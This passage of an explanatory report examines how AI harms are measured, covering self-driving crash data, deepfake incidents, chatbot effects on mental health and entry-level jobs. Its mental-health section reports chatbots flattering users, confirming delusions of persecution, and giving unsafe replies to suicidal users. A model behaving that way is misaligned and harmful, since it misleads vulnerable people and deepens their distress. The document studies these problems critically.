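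Cruise stopped driving in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the incident database, the monthly count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attributed to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone relying only on this news-based database could not have told that Cruise had stopped driving.

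Some of the disagreement arises because the two counts cover different events. The 75 incidents happened in several states and include Teslas with a human supervising and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. California's records include scrapes that no newspaper would report. The low correlation therefore means that a count of news stories is a poor substitute for a count of collisions, but not that journalists miss serious crashes.

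Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California, using mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. This estimated decline is large but not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this steep about 27 per cent of the time. The paper's suggestion that increased use explains the number of incidents, rather than increased danger, is plausible but unproven.

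The denominator is also too small. It comes from testing reports, which total at most 1.05 million miles a month across all companies. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives Waymo's driverless mileage for 2024 as 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles, or about 1.5 million a month for one company. Much of the commercial driving therefore seems to be missing. Because that driving grew fastest towards the end of the period, including it would probably make the fall in the crash rate steeper.

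### Six phases and an expert panel

Abraham and colleagues borrowed the idea of phases from the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments had to choose responses while case counts were incomplete. The table shows their six phases and how many months fell into each when they applied their rules to the database's self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

| Phase | Meaning | Months |
|---|---|---|
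| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody has looked | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls | 16 |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate stays high | 13 |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but are fewer and less severe for the amount of use | 26 |
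| Rare and mitigated | Controls work and incidents are infrequent | 0 |

A harm's phase is meant to guide the response. A regulator might only monitor a harm while it is rare, but investigate at once if it is expanding rapidly.

The rules classify each month by how far it is from the average and whether the recent trend is upwards, which works badly with so few incidents. The average was only 0.6 incidents a month, so no month counted as "rare", and a single incident anywhere made a month worse than average. Moving one threshold slightly shifted 26 months, a fifth of the record, between "mitigated" and "unmitigated". Where mileage data is missing, the rules cannot distinguish cars becoming more dangerous from more cars being on the road.

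For these reasons, the researchers would leave the final judgement to a panel of experts, who would know where the cars operate and what other evidence exists, and would treat the calculated phase as one piece of evidence. They tried this out by reasoning through the news reports themselves instead of recruiting a panel. They excluded Teslas and small trials outside California, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so a rise in incidents means more driving. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival, marked by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They say these events account for two of the most important changes in the official figures. The changes nearest to Cruise's arrival and withdrawal came in December 2021 and August 2023.

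This is weak support for a panel. The researchers had already analysed the DMV's records, so they knew which changes to look for. Their assumption also rules out what a panel would most need to notice, such as a software update that makes every mile more dangerous. They accept that they identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe the cars were. A fairer test would give several specialists only the news reports up to a certain month, ask each to name the phase, and check whether they agreed with one another and with the official figures.

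### Deepfakes and software bookmarks

The same paper applies the method to deepfakes (realistic faked images, video or sound), for which there is no official record. The database had 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or see, so the researchers used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a stand-in for exposure. GitHub users can give a program a star, which works like a public bookmark. The researchers added up the stars, halving the weight of old ones every two years, and adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

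After these adjustments, incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023. The result held when the researchers changed how quickly old stars lost weight and several other settings.

Stars can indicate roughly when free deepfake tools became popular, and whether reported incidents grew faster than interest in the tools. They cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they do not measure use. Some people star a program and never run it, while others make thousands of fakes with it or use a commercial app that has no stars. If stars and reported incidents both doubled while the number of deepfakes rose tenfold, incidents per star would stay constant, but incidents per deepfake would fall by 80 per cent.

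In the last eight months, incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, but the adjusted figure fell back almost to its long-run average because the programs had gained so many stars. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had simply grown faster than incidents. The choice of phase was also uncertain. Under their six-phase rules, the whole period after March 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the underlying risk.

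A regulator can stop a fleet of self-driving cars but cannot recall software that anonymous users have already copied. Uber suspended its self-driving tests soon after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In contrast, people had made thousands of copies of deepfake software before any authority was responsible for it, so the harm may have been entrenched before anyone could have counted it.

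### Whether the cars crash less than people do

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is difficult mainly because people do not report all their crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police. The newest independent comparison is an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues.

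They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control, along with two that had incomplete descriptions, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, where driverless Waymos did not yet go.

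The result depends heavily on that judgement, as the study's own figures show:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable, including "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely police-reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to the police. The researchers preferred the second row to the third because it was more cautious. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal record and found them for 16 per cent of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42 per cent of the "maybe" group and 68 per cent of the rest. That makes about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted.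 If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 would have involved the police, compared with the 64 the researchers counted. Waymo's advantage would then fall from 68 to about 59 per cent.

Waymo's mix of cities differed from that of other drivers, but adjusting for this makes little difference. If its cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes instead of 64, so the reduction is 67 per cent. This method is indirect standardisation, with cities in place of age groups.

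Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable. The injury figures support this, since fewer injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's injury crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81 per cent lower in Phoenix, although the two percentages together are based on only about a dozen Waymo crashes.

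Differences between roads are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit for either group, so researchers cannot compare the two on similar roads in the way that Westergaard compared Danish doctors with men in the same type of district. Slow streets have more junctions and parked cars but gentler impacts, so they might make Waymo's record look better or worse.

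*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises two studies that used other methods and also favour Waymo. Waymo's own researchers found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with human drivers in newer cars with modern safety features. Insurance claims don't depend on whether a crash is reported to the police, but Waymo had an interest in both results.

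*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crash that self-driving cars and human drivers have. This method needs no mileage, so it could include every company. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes were counted. In the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into a driverless car about eight times as often as a driverless car ran into another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Such comparisons use only crashes, as Chadwick used only deaths, so they cannot show whether a company's cars crash often.

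Jang also found ways that researchers could misread the federal data. Waymo describes the operator of a driverless car as "none" and Cruise always described it as remote, so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is a poor sign of severity, because companies tow cars that can no longer drive themselves even if the damage is slight. Companies also write their own crash descriptions. From these, a language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle.

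The injury figures also need adjusting for empty cars. Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, but about half of those in police-reportable crashes were empty. Jang found that among more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Having nobody in the car does prevent injuries, but if robotaxis drive many extra miles between passengers, those miles also put other road users at greater risk of being hit.

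Deaths are still too rare to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Nobody died in a reported crash involving a fully self-driving car during the IIHS study. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have had about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

People also disagree about whether human drivers are the right baseline. Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog called the human standard "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a car safe, but they think comparisons with average drivers and with careful drivers answer different questions. The average driver is the better baseline for estimating how many crashes people would have had driving the same miles.

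The researchers published this comparison nineteen months after the last crash it covers, three months longer than Farr took to produce his first abstract. By then Waymo's mileage had grown several times over. They say their method of reading every description is unsustainable. They want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and place, and to record crashes in the same categories the police use.

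## Chatbots and mental health: company figures, surveys and patient records

There is no official record of chatbots' effects on mental health like the one the United States has for self-driving car crashes. AI companies hold the conversations, hospitals hold the diagnoses, and surveys collect what people say about their own use. In a Congressional Research Service report, Greene-Sanders (2026) said that much of the evidence comes from short studies or the companies' own disclosures. Others have built on a figure from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

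### OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have a conversation with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

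OpenAI wrote its own case definition in guides that described the signs of distress, as well as good and bad replies, and it asked outside clinicians to review the guides. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped with the research. OpenAI then searched its own traffic for the signs, and warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

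The figure covers one week, and nobody can work out a yearly total from it without knowing how often the same people recur. At 1.2 million people a week, the total for the year would be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, and about 62 million if different people did each week.

Because these conversations are so rare, small errors in detecting them matter a great deal. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It did not publish its error rates, so the following numbers are invented. If 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide in a given week, a detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 of the other users will report about 1,500 people, or 0.15 per cent. Nearly half of them will be false alarms. If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the reported figure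 will drop to 0.115 per cent, even though the number of users planning suicide has not changed. OpenAI also admits, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that the software it uses to block dangerous content sometimes underestimates how serious a message is.

Even with a perfect detector, the 0.15 per cent would not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because it includes people who had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT, people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline, and people whom it made worse. Estimating the harm would require a baseline, the share of similar people who would have been planning suicide that week without a chatbot.

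OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's replies are closer to a measure of harm. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent in real conversations. But it did not give the starting rate, which might have fallen from 30 per cent to about 10, or from 3 per cent to about 1. In a test of more than 1,000 conversations, the updated model replied as OpenAI wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

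Clinicians also do not always agree on what counts as a bad reply. When they rated replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and OpenAI calls the raters' reliability only "fair".

### From one company's percentages to a national estimate

Mengesha and colleagues used these percentages to estimate harmful chatbot replies in the United States. Their monitoring question had four parts. The *subject* was conversations between American users and chatbots, the *opportunity* for harm was a request for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the *risk event* was a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and the *timeframe* was a calendar year.

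They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18 per cent were American, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of these users had a relevant conversation each week. For the share of bad replies, they read approximate values from OpenAI's charts: 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The table applies their assumptions to the first and last months of the period.

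| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Weekly users of all chatbots, United States | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week (0.15% of users) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations a week with a bad reply | 31,000 | 29,000 |

This gives the yearly totals already mentioned, which are 2.4 million bad replies in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 12 million in 2025. But the table shows that there were about as many bad replies per week at the end of the two years as at the beginning. On the same assumptions, the weekly number climbed to around 140,000 by July 2025 and then fell steeply when OpenAI changed its models. Comparing the two yearly totals hides this rise and fall, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a spike followed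 by a reversal look like a steady change.

The researchers label the trend "Mitigating", which means that exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not. Their simulation gave this label a probability of 58.6 per cent, against 31.6 per cent for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "Escalating", which means that both exposure and harm per exposure are growing. These probabilities depend on the researchers' rough judgement of how wrong their inputs might be. They assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5.

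The researchers point out that the label could mislead a reader who sees it without the totals. Someone deciding how many staff a crisis line needs should use the total, which rose, while an engineer checking whether a new model is safer than the last one should use the rate per conversation.

The estimate's main weakness is that it applies OpenAI's figures to every company and month. OpenAI published the 0.15 per cent figure in October 2025, but the calculation also uses it for January 2024, when chatbots had fewer users, who may have confided in them less. The threefold rise in relevant conversations therefore comes entirely from the growth in users. The estimate also assumes that Google's Gemini and every other chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of its users who have such conversations, although Gemini was the second most popular chatbot.

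If the other companies, which had about 40 per cent of users by the end of 2025, had made no improvement, there would have been about 5.3 million bad replies that year instead of 4 million, or 44 per cent of conversations instead of 33. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, so the label depends less on this assumption than the total does. Neither figure is much use for judging harm to teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known cases of suicide. Many teenagers use sites such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The site had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues note that such characters tend to agree with users instead of challenging them.

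News-based records could not fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues used software to count cases in the AI Incident Database, and it found two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The 2025 count was therefore not an independent check on the company's estimate.

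### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures on a different kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for what they call disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads people to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

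The researchers could seldom see what users valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower someone. In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another group of conversations, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next one.

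A small model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers use as an illustration, 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users.

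The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They think these are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. That is reasonable, but false alarms could also inflate the figures. The 0.048 per cent is about 720 conversations, and a model that wrongly flagged one conversation in every 10,000 would have produced 150 of them.

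Anthropic used its own model to judge its own product, so the checks on that model matter. The model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a lenient test for a study whose main findings concern severe cases, because it counts the ratings as agreeing even when a person rated a conversation moderate and the model rated it severe. The first screening also wrongly discarded a little over 10 per cent of the conversations it should have kept.

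The overall rate depends on what people use Claude for, just as a town's crude death rate depends on its mix of ages. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software, which made up around 40 per cent of use. If a chatbot had only these two kinds of conversation, with rates of 8 and 1 per cent, doubling the share about relationships from 10 to 20 per cent would raise the overall rate from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent, even if the chatbot's behaviour did not change. A comparison of Claude with a chatbot used mainly for companionship would therefore need to standardise the rates by topic.

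This problem affects the study's evidence on change over time. Among conversations users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models that month, but Sharma and colleagues say the kind of people who leave ratings, or their trust in AI, may also have changed.

Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People who enjoy being agreed with have no reason to complain, so a register based on complaints would miss these cases. A company that trained its models on such ratings might make the harm more common.

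The study also looks at each conversation separately, because privacy rules stopped the researchers from following a person across conversations. Twenty slightly flattering conversations with the same person would therefore look like twenty mild cases. Yet *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Others sleep badly or withdraw from friends, although no single message is unsafe. Tests of chatbots have a similar weakness. Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* (2026) reports that the leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but did worse when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation.

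Anthropic has since reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The figure was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. The overall rate is about a hundred times that in the earlier study of disempowerment, but the two are not directly comparable, because sycophancy is a milder fault and the newer figure leaves out conversations about software and other impersonal subjects.

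In a pilot in April and May 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers at Stanford and Oxford set the questions, and ran analyses for each group on about 250,000 Claude conversations. Letting outsiders set the questions makes it harder for a company to study only what suits it, though Anthropic's legal and privacy teams still had to approve each analysis. The data also leave out everyone who doesn't use Claude.

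### Surveys

Surveys can measure chatbot use across a whole population, which company records cannot. On 20 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, summarised the evidence in a *Science & Tech Spotlight*. The *Spotlight* says that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. It also says that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

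The figure of a fifth matches the result of a survey by the research organisation RAND, designed to be nationally representative and described in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). RAND invited 1,727 young people in November 2025, and 1,009 took part, according to AJMC (2026). EMARKETER's *1 in 5 youths now use AI for mental health support* reports that 19 per cent used AI for mental health support, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. Of those who used chatbots this way, 11 per cent did so weekly and 6 per cent daily or almost daily.

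With about 1,000 answers, a figure of 19 per cent could be off by two or three percentage points by chance. The absence of the 718 people who did not take part may distort the figure more, because nobody knows whether they were more or less likely to confide in a chatbot. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that many young people seem to confide in chatbots without telling parents or clinicians. Doctors cannot record this use in patients' notes if they have not heard about it.

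Estimates also vary with the question and the people asked. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35 per cent of American adults under 50 used AI for mental health support at least once a week. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German psychotherapy clinic, cites earlier estimates of 25 to 50 per cent, some from the general population and some only from people who already used chatbots. A person who once asked ChatGPT how to sleep better before an exam might answer yes to a question about "advice" and no to one about "support", so exposure needs a case definition as well as harm.

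None of these figures shows whether the chatbots did any harm. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots mostly hurt or help people who turn to them for loneliness, depression or stress. More said hurt than help, and many were unsure. These opinions are likely to depend on news coverage, as the incident databases do.

### Searching patients' notes

Danish researchers looked for harm from chatbots in the notes of 53,974 patients who had been in contact with the public psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty likely variants and misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, such as "ChatJPT". Of the 10.7 million notes, 181 notes on 126 patients contained one of the terms. Two researchers read these notes separately and then settled their disagreements.

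They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The largest groups were 11 people with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders. For example, some had used a chatbot to count calories and others to confirm a delusion. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

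Thirty-eight of 53,974 patients is about 7 in 10,000, but this is not the rate of harm, because staff did not ask everyone about chatbots and wrote about them only when the subject came up. If one patient in ten had used a chatbot, which seems a low guess for a group with a median age of 27, the notes mentioned it for only about one user in 43. The search would also have missed any note that named Gemini or Character.AI without calling it a chatbot.

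The number of mentions rose over time. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks part of this rise came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also thinks that with these 38 cases the researchers are "only seeing the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right about both, in which case the records understate how much harm there is and exaggerate how fast it is growing. The researchers stress that they did not establish that chatbots caused the harm, since they could not know how the same patients would have fared without one.

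The news-based record of the study omits these cautions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the study's entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The monitor's software wrote this summary and recorded the study, with its 38 possible cases of harm, as a single incident.

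*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an American study, used a stricter case definition. It searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. The notes of 73 such patients mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", mostly because a chatbot had reinforced ideas that were already distorted. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. A keyword search alone would have counted both groups together, although someone who believes that an AI is controlling the television may never have used one.

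The study reports that most cases of AI psychosis came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But 23 of the study's 40 months also followed the release, so most cases would probably have come after it even if the monthly number had stayed the same. Chatbot use was also growing. To blame GPT-4o, researchers would need to know how many patients used it and how many used something else.

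Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a plan for a similar search of anonymised records, which will also examine which groups of patients use chatbots and how. The search will still depend on what staff chose to write down. If clinics asked every new patient the same question about chatbots, including those who seemed to be doing well, they would have a denominator for calculating rates.

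### Who turns to a chatbot

People who are already distressed are more likely to seek out a chatbot, which makes both the surveys and the patient records harder to interpret. In the RAND survey, 28 per cent of young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health used chatbots for advice, compared with 19 per cent overall. A survey of 20,847 American adults, summarised by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, found that people who used chatbots for personal reasons were more likely to report symptoms of depression or anxiety. It is unclear whether chatbot use caused these symptoms or resulted from them.

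This selection can be strong enough to make a chatbot look harmful when it has no effect or even helps. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are already distressed. A chatbot is a confidant for 40 per cent of the distressed teenagers and 10 per cent of the others. Over the next year, 30 per cent of the distressed teenagers and 5 per cent of the others become depressed, and chatbot use doesn't affect either rate.

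| | Already distressed | Not distressed | Become depressed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 chatbot users | 80 | 80 | 28 | 17.5% |
| 840 non-users | 120 | 720 | 72 | 8.6% |

In this example, the users become depressed at twice the rate of the non-users even though the chatbot has no effect on anyone. If it prevented a quarter of the users' cases, their rate would still be 13 per cent, one and a half times the non-users' rate. Doctors at London's hospitals made a similar objection to comparisons with country hospitals, which took healthier patients.

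Comparing distressed users with distressed non-users would solve the problem in this example, but only if researchers had measured distress before the teenagers began using the chatbot. Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would do this. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who had never had a diagnosis of depression and record their mental health, family circumstances, friendships and social media use. They would track chatbot use for a year through questionnaires and phone logs, then identify who had become depressed, using either a diagnosis or a score on a standard questionnaire.

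Such a study would still struggle to separate the effect of the conversations from that of lost sleep or fewer evenings with friends, because heavy chatbot use takes time away from other activities. The chatbot would also change during the year as companies updated their models. And because the study would exclude anyone with an earlier diagnosis of depression, it could not show whether chatbots make existing depression worse. The Danish patients were all already receiving psychiatric care, which suggests that some of the harm occurs in people with existing illness.

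Parikh and colleagues also suggest using companies' changes to their chatbots as natural experiments. When a company alters its safety filters, many users get a different chatbot on the same day, for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. Researchers could check whether hospital visits then changed more in places or age groups where many people used the chatbot. This avoids much of the selection problem, but researchers would need the company to provide the dates of the changes and local user numbers.

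A comparison of totals shows only the net effect. If chatbots kept 50 people out of a crisis and pushed 50 others into one, the number of hospital visits would not change. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm that chatbots prevent, which makes sense for judging whether a product does more good than harm. But a company could still help the people its product pushed into a crisis, even if the product kept as many others out of one. A register would have to count both groups, including cases like the 32 constructive ones in the Danish notes.

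### Hospital visits in New Jersey

Hospital figures have misled people about young people's mental health before. Many people who blame social media for a teenage mental health crisis point to a rise in hospital visits for suicidal behaviour during the 2010s, as smartphones spread. Corredor-Waldron and Currie's *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?* examined this rise using every hospital visit in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019.

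One study found that adolescents' suicide-related visits rose in 2012, after new recommendations on screening, and more sharply in 2016 and 2017, after changes in how hospitals coded suicidal thoughts. Meanwhile, the rates of self-harm, attempted suicide and completed suicide were "essentially flat", according to the study's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Is the rising youth suicide rate overstated?* (2023).

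A change in coding can easily have an effect this large. Suppose that every year 100 teenagers come to a hospital after harming themselves, and another 200 come for other reasons but have suicidal thoughts. If staff record those thoughts in half of the 200, the hospital will report 200 suicide-related visits. If a new rule leads them to record nine in ten, it will report 280, a rise of 40 per cent, even though the number of teenagers who harmed themselves is still 100.

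The finding weakened one argument against social media, which relied on hospital figures and smartphone use rising at the same time. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Are the Kids Sort of Alright After All* says the finding raises the question of how much of the supposed trend, whatever people think caused it, reflects a real change in mental health. *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us About Child Mental Health?* (Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism to emergency departments across the United States, where it says changing conventions on screening, definitions and coding have "profoundly affected" the figures.

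The hospital totals could not show that more teenagers were having suicidal thoughts. Screening may well have found teenagers who had been having them all along and needed help, and the study did not suggest that the extra cases were false. The study also did not rule out harm from social media, because it covered only New Jersey and a teenager can be miserable for years without going to hospital.

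The same thing could easily happen with chatbots. Clinicians are hearing more about them, and Østergaard wants colleagues to discuss them with patients. If hospitals take that advice, recorded cases will jump, even if chatbots become safer that year. Hospitals can prepare by noting the date they start asking, and by counting self-harm injuries and suicide attempts separately from suicidal thoughts. Counts of injuries and attempts depend less on what staff ask, but these events are rarer, so more people will have used the chatbot before an increase can be distinguished from chance.

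## Entry-level jobs: official statistics and employers' stated reasons

Payroll companies and government surveys count jobs every month, so researchers have much better records of employment than of chatbots' effects on mental health. They still disagree about whether AI is reducing the number of entry-level jobs. This harm would be diffuse because a firm that hires eight graduates instead of ten dismisses nobody, and none of the applicants it rejects can know whether they would have had one of the two missing jobs. Researchers can look for this loss in employment totals or ask employers why they made cuts.

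### A gap of 19 per cent

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

The records did not show who used AI, so the economists estimated exposure from people's occupations. They sorted occupations into five groups using an earlier study's ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. Software development is among the most exposed occupations and cleaning among the least. A programmer therefore counts as highly exposed even if their employer bans AI.

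They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This figure is a relative gap, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by only about 2 per cent, while employment grew in every older age group.

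The gap can also open when young people choose different work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and then 100 who would have entered exposed occupations enter less exposed ones instead. Exposed occupations now employ 900 young people, 18 per cent fewer than the 1,100 in less exposed ones, even though all 2,000 have jobs. Someone who trained as a programmer and ends up working in a warehouse has still lost something, but a register should count that loss separately from unemployment.

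Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. The gap among young workers came from slower hiring rather than more dismissals, since the rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell after 2022.

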